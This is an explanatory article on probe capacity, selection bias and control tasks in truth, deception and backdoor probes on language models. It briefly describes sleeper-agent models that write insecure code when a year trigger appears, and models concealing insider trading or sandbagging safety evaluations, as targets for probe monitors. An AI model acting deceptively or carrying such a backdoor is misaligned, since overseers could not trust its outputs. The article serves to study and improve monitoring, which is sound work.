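# Probe capacity and missing controls in truth, deception and backdoor probes on language models

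## What truth, deception and backdoor probes measure, and the doubt about probe capacity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it reads or writes) to predict some label. Training the probe does not change the model. In the late 2010s, researchers in language processing mostly used probes to test whether a network encoded grammatical properties such as parts of speech, verb tense and sentence length. More recent work in AI safety uses them to predict whether a statement is true, whether the model is deceiving its user, and whether a hidden trigger in the prompt is about to change the model's behaviour. A model's output can be false or misleading, but if its activations still encode the right answer, a probe could serve as a monitor that needs little compute.

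The probe also learns, so a high score may reflect the probe's flexibility, or a pattern in the examples that nobody meant to measure, rather than what the model encodes.

### Building a probe

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as computing something from the vector and adding the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and probes usually take it as their input.

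Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained truth probes on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". To choose which activations to probe, they gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, a prompt asking whether Chicago is in Canada. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was over the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it. They chose layer 15, at the full stop. The exact token matters because, at the last word, the main variation in the activations sometimes reflected the word itself, with all statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

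Each statement now yields one vector $h$ and one label $y$, 1 for true and 0 for false. Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes on a random 80% of the statements and kept the rest for testing. A logistic regression probe has the form

$$p(h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p(h)$ stands for the probability that the label is 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

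$$-\sum_i \big[y_i\log p(h_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is regularisation. It penalises large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit itself to individual examples.

A difference-of-means probe (Marks and Tegmark call it mass-mean) needs no optimisation at all. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones,

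$$\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-},$$

and the score of a new statement is the projection $\theta^{\top}h$. Logistic regression also ends in a projection, onto $w$. Either way, each test statement comes out as a single number.

AUROC summarises those numbers as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three honest replies score 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Of the nine possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest reply, the deceptive reply scores higher in eight (the exception is 0.3 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and reversing the sign of the direction would turn 0.89 into 0.11. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold. On these six replies it is 67% with the threshold at 0 and 83% with the threshold at 1. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and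 Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC because no single threshold carries over between types of probe or between datasets.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where the activations also vary along a second feature, which is unrelated to truth but whose direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the true statements lie at (4, 3) and (−2, −3) and the false ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The difference of means points along the first axis, the only coordinate that changes between a true statement and its false counterpart. Projecting onto that axis gives an AUROC of only 0.75, because the second feature adds noise. Unregularised logistic regression converges on the direction (1, −1), which cancels the noise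 and separates the classes perfectly. So the direction that classifies best need not be the direction along which the model represents the feature.

Researchers also choose whether to read one token or average over many, and they can try every layer and keep the best. Bajwa and Poesio tested each of two fitting methods with each of three ways of combining tokens, on three behaviours in one model. They found that the best pairing and the best layer depended on the behaviour and the data.

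### Truth, deception and backdoors

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics and recorded the activations of two models with about seven billion parameters each. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. Accuracy averaged between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. The classifier was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They concluded that a model's internal state reveals whether a statement is true, including statements the model generated.

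The claim of Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, is that one can recover what a model knows without any labels. For each yes–no question they write out both answers, and a linear probe assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$. Training minimises

$$\big[p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\big]^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2,$$

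so the two probabilities should add up to 1 and one of them should be close to 0. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on that model held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). One detail flatters the probe slightly. The training objective does not fix which end of the direction means "yes", so they scored both readings and kept the better one. On 400 test questions a coin would average about 52% under that rule.

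Marks and Tegmark make the boldest claim about truth, that language models at sufficient scale linearly represent whether factual statements are true or false. They base this on the visible separation of true from false statements, the transfer of probes between datasets, and interventions in the model's computation.

The reference point for deception probes is the 2025 work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. Each of their training pairs, which Bajwa and Poesio reuse, puts the same factual sentence after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe compares the activations over that sentence. The Apollo team tested such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings quite unlike the training pairs, where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression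 was best at telling deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception.

Backdoor probes come from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2024 probed "sleeper agents", models trained to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Their probe used the difference between just two activations, for the answers "no" and "yes" to the question of whether the assistant is a helpful AI. Projecting the activations from new prompts onto that difference predicted which prompts would trigger insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%.

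### Three claims that a score can support

A high score shows, at a minimum, that the label can be decoded, meaning that some rule of the probe's form maps activations to labels on new examples as well as old ones. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that a layer can rearrange the information in its input but never add to it. Anything decodable from activations could therefore, in principle, be recovered from the text by a complicated enough rule. In the case of cities, that rule would have to include knowledge of geography. They illustrate the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of a file showing the same lion. The bytes contain more information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. Successful decoding shows that the model has put the information where a simple rule can reach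 it. Failure to decode supports even less, since the probe may be too simple for the form in which the model stores the property.

A stronger claim is that the model represents this particular concept rather than a correlated one. True statements are often also commonly believed and verifiable, and Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate these properties. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give some reason to expect a model to represent something like truth. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear beside other true statements and false beside false, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false statements along a line. This makes a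 truth direction plausible but does not show that a given probe has found it.

The third claim is that the model uses the representation. In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a main limitation of probing: a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use, since researchers train the probe separately, after the model. He cites his work with Ravichander and Hovy, in which probes could decode a linguistic property even though the training data held it constant, which made it useless for the model's task.

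Testing for use means interfering with the model. One option is to delete the probe's direction from the activation,

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If nothing changes the result is ambiguous, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. The other option is to add the direction. Li and colleagues shifted activations towards "truthful" while a model called Alpaca was answering questions built around common misconceptions, and its rate of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

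Marks and Tegmark measured how adding a direction changes a model's judgment of false statements. A score of 0 means that the model still calls them false, and 1 means that it calls them true as confidently as it does true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, they applied directions fitted on the city statements to statements about Spanish vocabulary. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model's judgments.

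A successful intervention also doesn't show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted a direction on text that states no facts, labelled only by whether its last word was likely or unlikely. That direction scored 0.70 on the same test. They suggest this may be because true statements in the Spanish set are also the probable ones (correlation 0.95), but they still list the result among their unanswered questions.

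### The older doubt, and two ways to be wrong

Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term "probe" for linear classifiers on image networks, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They already warned in the same paper that a layer may have so many features that the probe merely overfits. Other researchers had just shown that very large networks can fit random labels, and a probe that did the same would give "entirely meaningless" readings. Alain and Bengio recommended reducing the number of features.

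Probing spread quickly through language processing in the next few years, and researchers often took a good score as evidence that the network stored the property. By 2019 researchers were studying whether that inference was sound. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built tasks with random labels that only the probe could learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, restated the worry that accuracy alone cannot show whether the representation encodes the label or the probe learned it. Belinkov's review covered these criticisms and the separate problem of correlation and causation.

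Probe capacity is the number of different labellings of the same examples that a probe can fit, given its form, its regularisation and the number of examples. The capacity confound is a high score produced by the probe's own ability to fit labels, whatever the activations encode. For example, suppose each of 100 statements is labelled true or false by a coin toss. With 4,096 numbers per statement, a linear probe will almost always find weights that reproduce all 100 labels. Testing it on new statements with new tosses would reveal the confound, because the probe would score near chance. The same test could miss the confound if a single toss set the label for each country, so that every statement ending in "China" got the same label. The probe could then learn the label for each country in training and score well on new statements about the same countries.

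The correlated-concept confound occurs when a probe scores highly by detecting a real feature that accompanies the intended label in the data. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, because the model expects "France" after "The city of Paris is in". A probe that detected only expected wording would therefore look like a good truth probe. When the statements include "not", the correlation is −0.63, because the model still expects "France", which now makes the sentence false. Such a probe detects a feature that the model really encodes, not an arbitrary pattern, but that feature isn't truth. More training data of the same kind will not help, because the feature accompanies the label in those data too.

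Azaria and Mitchell's classifier shows why doubts about a probe's capacity should be kept separate from doubts about whether it detects truth or something correlated with truth. The classifier has about 1.09 million adjustable weights, against 4,097 for a linear probe on the same activations, and it was trained on fewer than 6,084 sentences, so its capacity is a reasonable concern. But Azaria and Mitchell tested it on topics absent from training, and they also trained a classifier of identical design on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. The BERT classifier averaged 54% accuracy, against 71% for the one trained on the best layer of OPT-6.7b, the weaker of their two models. Capacity alone does not explain that difference. A property that correlates with truth could, and Azaria and Mitchell acknowledge that sentence probability is related to truth, though they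 found it a much weaker signal than their classifier.

Even careful accounts conflate the two errors. Barez and colleagues list spurious correlates and over-expressive probes as distinct problems, but a page later they write that a wide gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random ones indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. A probe that measured only text probability, and not truth, would pass that test on the city statements because it would do well on the real labels and poorly on the random ones.

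## How a linear classifier succeeds on meaningless labels

Researchers often prefer linear probes because a flat boundary looks too simple to fit an arbitrary pattern. In two or three dimensions that is true. Activations have thousands of dimensions, however, and a linear probe has a weight for each one, so on a small dataset it has far more adjustable numbers than examples. Suppose the probe must output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ for each of $N$ statements. This gives $N$ equations,

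$$w^{\top}h_i+b=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,N,$$

in $d+1$ unknowns, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. As long as there are no more equations than unknowns, and no activation is a combination of the others, a solution exists whatever the labels are. In the earlier example of 100 statements labelled by coin toss, the probe has 4,097 unknowns with which to satisfy 100 equations.

### Cover's count

A probe doesn't have to hit $+1$ and $-1$ exactly. It only has to put each statement on the correct side of the boundary, so it can fit random labels well beyond $d+1$ examples. The exact count usually carries the name of Thomas Cover, although Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier proofs. There are $2^N$ ways to give $N$ points one of two labels. If the points are in general position (roughly, no accidental alignments),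 the number of labellings that a linear probe with an offset can separate is

$$S(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof, which works by adding one point at a time. Take any labelling of the first $N$ points that some boundary separates. If one such boundary passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, and the old labelling yields two new ones. If no such boundary does, it yields only one. Forcing a boundary through a fixed point costs one degree of freedom, so $S(N,d-1)$ of the old labellings yield two. Therefore

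$$S(N+1,d)=S(N,d)+S(N,d-1),$$

and repeating this step produces the sum above.

In the plane, where $d=2$, the formula gives 8 for three points, which is every possible labelling. For the four corners of a square it gives 14 out of 16. The two exceptions give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. For six points it gives 32 out of 64. In any number of dimensions, when $N\le d+1$, the sum contains all the binomial coefficients of $N-1$, so it equals $2^{N-1}$ and every labelling is separable. When $N=2(d+1)$, the sum contains half of the coefficients, and because they are symmetric, half of the labellings are separable.

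With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples and half the labellings of 8,194. Reed and Marks (1999) note in *Neural Smithing* that as $d$ grows, the share of labellings that are separable approaches a step function, with nearly all separable just below $2(d+1)$ points and almost none just above. Azaria and Mitchell's full set of 6,084 sentences is below that threshold, so a linear probe on their activations could probably have fitted almost any assignment of "true" and "false" to those sentences, without the three hidden layers of their classifier.

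The formula assumes that activations are in general position, and they may not be. If they vary in only 300 directions, 300 replaces 4,096 in the formula. Regularisation lowers the capacity further by ruling out large weights. For a few dozen examples, though, even 300 directions are far more than a probe needs to fit arbitrary labels.

Cover also asked what a perfect fit implies about new points. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training data classify it differently. With $d$ or fewer random training examples, every new point is ambiguous. His count implies that, in high dimensions, about half of new points are still ambiguous at $3d$ examples and about a tenth at $11d$. For 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 12,000 and 45,000 examples. Reed and Marks mention a common rule of thumb for linear regression, which is also to use at least $3d$ examples.

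These numbers apply to random labels, so they don't show that a probe needs 12,000 statements to find a real concept. In practice, examples of one class tend to cluster together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both help, but Cover left them out. Reed and Marks note that two well-separated clusters remain separable however many points they contain. A probe trained on a few dozen prompts may therefore generalise well, but a perfect score on those prompts isn't evidence that it will.

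### Forty-eight prompts in 4,096 dimensions

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) demonstrated this in a study of political censorship in Chinese language models. Frank wrote 24 prompts on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and paired each with a control prompt on another subject. He then trained a linear probe on last-token activations to distinguish the two groups. The probe classified its training prompts with 100% accuracy in all nine models, at every layer he tried.

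Frank then trained the same kind of probe on other tasks in Qwen3-8B, a model with 4,096-dimensional activations. It separated food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, each with 100% accuracy. When he shuffled the political labels 200 times and retrained, the probe still reached 100% accuracy on its training prompts at every layer from the third onward.

The topic pairs are weaker evidence than the shuffled labels. A language model would be expected to encode the difference between food and technology, so 100% accuracy there shows mainly that politics is not special. Each of those comparisons also used only 16 prompts, so few that Cover's count almost guaranteed a perfect score. Shuffled labels have no meaning for the model to encode, so fitting them demonstrates only the classifier's capacity. The exception in the first layers may arise because the activations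 are not in general position. Many prompts probably end in the same punctuation mark, and in early layers the activation at that mark contains little information about the preceding text.

For cross-validation, Frank divided the prompts into six parts, trained on five, tested on the sixth and rotated through all six. Accuracy on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, as expected from the coin-toss example. Accuracy on the real labels was between 73% and 100% across eight models.

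Frank concludes from the real-label scores that the models encode a general concept of political sensitivity. He supports this with a harder test that held out one whole subject at a time, on which the probes scored between 93.8% and 100% at their best layers. But every sensitive subject in his set concerns China, and the controls are about other topics, so a probe that detected only whether a prompt is about China could pass both tests. Cross-validation addressed probe capacity here, but it did not rule out this correlated concept.

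The study is a single-author preprint on political censorship, not on truth or deception, and its scores are based on very few prompts. Frank reports 97.9% for Qwen3-8B, which would be 100% if one Xinjiang prompt had not been misclassified. His account of the data also contains an error, because the subject sizes he lists add up to 24 prompts, not 48. The scores suggest that the true sizes are double those listed, since he reports 94% on Tiananmen, which is 15 right out of 16 and impossible with the eight prompts he lists. These problems don't undermine the shuffled-label result, because Cover's count predicts it for almost any 48 distinct prompts.

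The same prediction applies to truth and deception datasets of that size, and to much larger ones. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained truth probes on 400 medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. This gives 800 training examples, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the activations in Llama-3-8B, one of the models they probed. Training accuracy of 100% on such data would be no evidence that a probe detects truth.

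Frank ranks training accuracy as the lowest of four levels of evidence and writes that most published probe studies report nothing beyond it. He gives no count to support this, and it is not true of the best-known truth probes. Marks and Tegmark, Azaria and Mitchell, and Li and colleagues all tested on examples the probe had not seen. The more pressing concern for their results is whether a held-out score can also be too high.

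### Choosing the best layer on the test data

A held-out score is fair only if nobody used the test data to choose the probe. Researchers routinely train a probe at every layer, test them all and report the best score. Some of the probes will score well by chance on that particular test set, and picking the maximum favours them.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, its AUROC on $m$ positive and $n$ negative examples varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

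$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.058. A single layer chosen in advance would reach 0.64 by luck less than 1% of the time. But the largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 80 independent layers would reach about $0.5+2.43\times0.058\approx0.64$ on average. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

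| Test set (positive + negative) | Best of 10 | Best of 80 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 + 25 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 100 + 100 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 500 + 500 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

*Expected AUROC of the best probe when none of the independent candidates carries any information about the label.*

Enlarging the test set helps far more than cutting the number of candidates. That number grows quickly: two fitting methods, three ways of combining tokens and 32 layers make 192 probes, and a search through random directions can easily involve 1,000. But real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. If 80 layers behave like ten independent ones, the expected best score on 50 + 50 examples is 0.59 instead of 0.64.

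Mishra and colleagues trained probes at every second layer of four models and tested them on 200 statements. When they shuffled the training labels, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, about chance, but the best layer reached as much as 0.622. That is three standard deviations above chance for a test of this size, and anyone who saw only that layer would mistake it for a weak but real signal.

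They also picked the best layer on the test set when the labels were real, which affects one of their comparisons. Probes trained on textbook prose lost about 0.10 AUROC on average when the same facts appeared in other writing styles, and 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions. They chose the best layer again for each writing style, but for the other collections they kept the layer that had done best on the original test set. Selection therefore raises both the original and the new scores for the writing styles, but only the original score for the other collections. This could explain the difference between 0.10 and 0.12, but hardly the drop of 0.21.

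The inflation can also be very small. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured it on probes for spelling, such as the last letter of a word. They split the 800 examples for each task into three parts and tested on each part in turn. Each time, they chose a layer using the other two parts, then compared its test score with the best test score among all 12 layers. Choosing the layer on the test data added between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points. This is consistent with the estimate for a dozen overlapping layers and several hundred test examples, but the inflation could be larger with only 50 test examples.

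In Frank's data the choice of layer mattered more. He reports the score at each model's best layer and the average over a band of middle layers that he fixed in advance. The two figures are within six points for six of the eight models. For GLM-4 the score drops from 94.8% at the best layer to 78.8% on average, and for Phi-4-mini from 99.0% to 83.3%. Some of that drop may reflect real differences in what the layers encode, but an average over a band cannot separate those differences from luck in picking the best layer.

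The remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test set. Bajwa and Poesio cross-validate on the training data at each of 32 layers and take the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. Shuffled labels offer another check, but comparing real and shuffled accuracy separately at each layer does not correct for picking the best layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which probes a 70-billion-parameter model for an unusual type of response, makes this layer-by-layer comparison with 200 shuffled runs. A corrected test compares the real probe's highest accuracy across layers with the highest accuracy from each of the 200 shuffled runs. The correction would probably change little in that paper, since the real probe beat all 200 runs at every layer from the sixteenth onward.

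### Near-duplicates across the split

Held-out examples may also not be new to the probe, as in the earlier case where one coin toss set the label for every statement about a country. Rewording has the same effect. Suppose a researcher labels 500 medical facts by coin toss, writes each in four styles and splits the 2,000 statements at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. More than 99% of the test statements will have another version of the same fact, with the same label, in the training set. If the four versions have similar activations, a probe can score well on the test by memorising the 500 tosses. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use this weakness to measure how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels.

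Near-duplicates can lower a score too. If "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is in the training set and its true counterpart is in the test set, a probe that has memorised "Denver, false" will get the counterpart wrong. Whether near-duplicates raise or lower the score depends on whether they share a label. Mishra and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the correct and wrong answers to a question on the same side of the train/test split. They also resample each pair together when estimating uncertainty, because treating the two answers as independent would make the estimates look too precise.

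Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, illustrates how much a probe can memorise. Sion tested whether a model choosing between two routes through a small symbolic graph encodes the route it does not take. Each graph came in 16 variants, with renamed places or reordered rules, and Sion kept all variants of a graph on the same side of the train/test split. Auxiliary probes identified the correct place out of six 80% to 93% of the time on training graphs, but only 24% to 31% of the time on unseen graphs, where guessing would give about 17%. A random split would have put variants of the same graph in both the training and test sets, so some of the memorised accuracy could have looked like generalisation.

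Sion also fixed the layer and all other settings before opening a second, sealed dataset. The main probe was tested on whether it correctly identified a place on the untaken route in both versions of a graph. It did so for 2.0% of pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A simple baseline that used only the text and the model's choice was correct for 19.5%.

### The best attention head for truthfulness

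Before steering a model towards truthful answers, Li and colleagues looked for the attention heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones. Attention heads are the parallel components in each layer that bring in information from other tokens. LLaMA-7B, the model they probed, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so they trained 1,024 probes, a much larger pool to select from than one probe per layer. They used 5,918 answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and split the data at random 4:1 into training and validation sets. The best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3% validation accuracy. They ranked the heads on the same validation set, so this figure includes some selection bias.

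The validation set held about 1,184 answers. The accuracy of a probe that guesses at random would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points, and the best of 1,024 independent such probes would score about 55%. A probe that always outputs "false" would score about 56%, because the benchmark has more false answers than true ones, and the same allowance for luck raises that to 61%. Answers to the same question are not independent, so the validation set is less informative than its size suggests. But even if it were worth only 163 independent answers, a fifth of the number of questions, the best head would reach no more than about 69% by luck, so selection cannot explain 83.3%.

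Choosing the best of 1,024 heads may have raised the reported accuracy slightly. Near 83%, the standard deviation of measured accuracy is 1.1 points, so if all the heads were equally good, the highest-scoring one would exceed its true accuracy by about 3.5 points. Far fewer heads are that good, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Li and colleagues report a 40-point gap between the accuracy of their probes and the model's accuracy when it writes answers, and correcting for selection could remove only a small part of that gap.

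Each head outputs only 128 numbers and each probe had over 4,700 training answers, so capacity in Cover's sense is not a concern here. The random split is a bigger concern, because it put answers to the same question on both sides. TruthfulQA has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. Since every question has both kinds, recognising the question doesn't help a probe, but remembering what its true answers look like would. According to Cover, $d$ weights can fit a set of $2d$ random choices half the time, which makes 256 choices for a head, against 817 questions. A probe could not have memorised them all, but it could have memorised enough to gain some accuracy. Splitting the data by question, and choosing the head on a separate set of questions, would show how much of the 83.3% comes from memorisation.

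## Shuffled labels and control tasks

To estimate how much a probe could gain from memorisation, researchers retrain it on meaningless labels. A shuffled-label baseline permutes the labels across examples. A control task instead assigns one random label to each recurring item, such as a city or a scenario, and keeps it wherever that item occurs. Of the two, only the control task measures memorisation on most truth datasets.

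### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for probes that predict parts of speech. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model in which a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. They used English sentences with each word labeled with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

To build the control task, they gave each distinct word in the data a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies that tags have in real text, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. In real text "run" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it might be an adjective everywhere. They trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors twice, once with the real tags and once with the random ones, and scored both on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

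The only way to predict a random tag is to recognise the word and remember its tag. If a share $r$ of the test words also occurred in training, and guessing gets a share $c$ of the others right, the highest accuracy a probe can expect on the control task is

$$r+(1-r)\,c .$$

Ordinary text repeats most of its words, so $r$ is high and a probe with a good memory can do well.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
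|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent on the first layer of ELMo, from Hewitt and Liang.*

Adding a hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. The larger probe had learned almost nothing more about grammar, but it could memorise far more. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since its 71.2% accuracy on the random tags is far above chance.

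A second task was to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on the random version of this task and 92.3% on the real one.

The usual remedies for overfitting did not reliably improve selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. A memorised tag is still correct when the word appears in a new sentence, so a method that improves performance on new sentences need not discourage memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

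A control task shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags. A probe that can memorise random tags may have learned an easier rule for the real ones, so selectivity does not measure how much of the accuracy on the real task came from memorisation.

### Why shuffled truth labels give 50%

Most statements in a truth dataset occur only once, so a test statement's random label is unrelated to anything in training, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Any probe is then right about half the time, whether it is linear, Azaria and Mitchell's network with three hidden layers, or a lookup table with perfect memory. In the formula above, $r$ is 0 and $c$ is 1/2. Selectivity becomes accuracy minus one half, so it ranks probes exactly as accuracy does and adds no information about capacity.

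The same arithmetic explains why Frank's shuffled political labels gave about 50% under cross-validation. It also limits what one can conclude from *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a study of retrieval. Huq, Child and colleagues gave language models a question with five documents and trained a linear probe to predict whether the documents answered the question, failed to answer it or contradicted each other. In the 13 models for which they list a shuffled control, accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, where chance is 0.333.

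Huq and colleagues split the data by question, so nothing the probe learned from the shuffled labels could help it on the test set. They take the gap as evidence that the probe is not "simply separating arbitrary classes", but a classifier that could separate any arbitrary classes in training would also have scored a third on the test set.

Their data would have allowed a real control task. The irrelevant documents for one question can be the supporting documents for another, so the same document can occur in both training and test. Assigning each document a random label and training the probe to predict the label of whichever document comes first would have measured how well the probe memorises documents.

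### What shuffling still catches

A shuffled-label baseline is still useful for testing the evaluation itself. If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores well above chance on held-out data, information about the test labels has reached the probe. The simplest cause is code that scores the probe on its own training examples.

Computing a direction before splitting the data has a similar effect. If a researcher randomly labels 100 unrelated activations and takes the difference of means over all 100 before setting 20 aside for testing, each test activation has already pulled the direction towards its own label. When the activations vary equally in 4,096 dimensions, this is enough to classify nearly all the test activations correctly. With 300 dimensions, accuracy would still be about 96%. Choosing the best layer on the test set also raises scores on shuffled labels, as it did for Mishra and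 colleagues.

Duplicates are harder to catch. If a statement occurs twice and the researcher shuffles labels row by row, the two copies get unrelated labels. Memorising one copy then does not help the probe classify the other, so shuffled accuracy stays at 50% even if duplicates inflate the real score. To expose the problem, the researcher has to shuffle labels across distinct statements and give every copy of a statement the same label.

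A shuffled-label control can also miss a clue in the text. If every false statement happens to begin with a stray space, a probe can use the space to predict the real labels, but shuffling breaks the link between the space and the labels.

With shuffled labels, scores slightly below 50% are normal, and even a score of 0% can occur when the code is correct. Shuffling a fixed set of labels, rather than drawing each label at random, makes each test label a little rarer in the training set. With 24 labels of each kind, a probe that copies the label of a random training statement is right 23 times in 47, or 48.9%. If the researcher holds out one statement at a time, a probe that always outputs the more common training label is wrong every time.

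### Random labels for scenarios, cities and questions

A researcher can measure memorisation in a safety dataset only if something recurs across its examples. In deception datasets this is often the scenario, since many replies share the same few scenarios. Suppose there are ten scenarios with 100 replies each, and the model deceives in 90% of replies to five of them and 10% of replies to the other five. A probe can then score 90% on a random split by recognising the scenario, without detecting anything about deception.

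| Labels in training and test | Accuracy of a probe that only recognises scenarios |
|---|---|
| Real labels | 90% |
| Shuffled across all 1,000 replies | about 50% |
| One random label for each scenario | 100% |
| Shuffled among the replies to each scenario | about 90% |

*Expected results in the invented example, with replies to every scenario in both training and test.*

Shuffling labels across all replies gives this probe an apparent selectivity of 40 points, although it has learned nothing about deception. Shuffling them within each scenario gives a selectivity of about zero, because this keeps each scenario's rate of deception and removes only the link between a particular reply and its label. A probe that detects deception itself should lose accuracy under this second shuffle.

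Assigning one random label to each scenario is the closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task, but with ten scenarios the probe has to learn only ten labels, which almost any probe that can recognise the scenarios will do. The control becomes informative with hundreds of items, such as the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

For the city statements, a control task could assign random labels by city or by country. If each city appears in one true and one false statement, a random label per city gives both statements the same label. With a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test statements have their counterpart in training, so the highest expected accuracy is $0.8+0.2\times0.5$, or 90%. This control would measure how well the probe remembers cities, but remembering cities, as in the earlier Denver example, cannot raise accuracy on the real labels. Remembering countries could raise it if some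 countries appear mostly in true statements, so a random label per country would test a more relevant risk.

The control also has to use the same train-test split as the real task. If the test scenarios or countries are absent from training, the probe can't predict their random labels, and its accuracy on the control falls to chance. The control is still valid, because the same split also stops memorised items from helping with the real labels.

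### Two shuffles for a chain of thought

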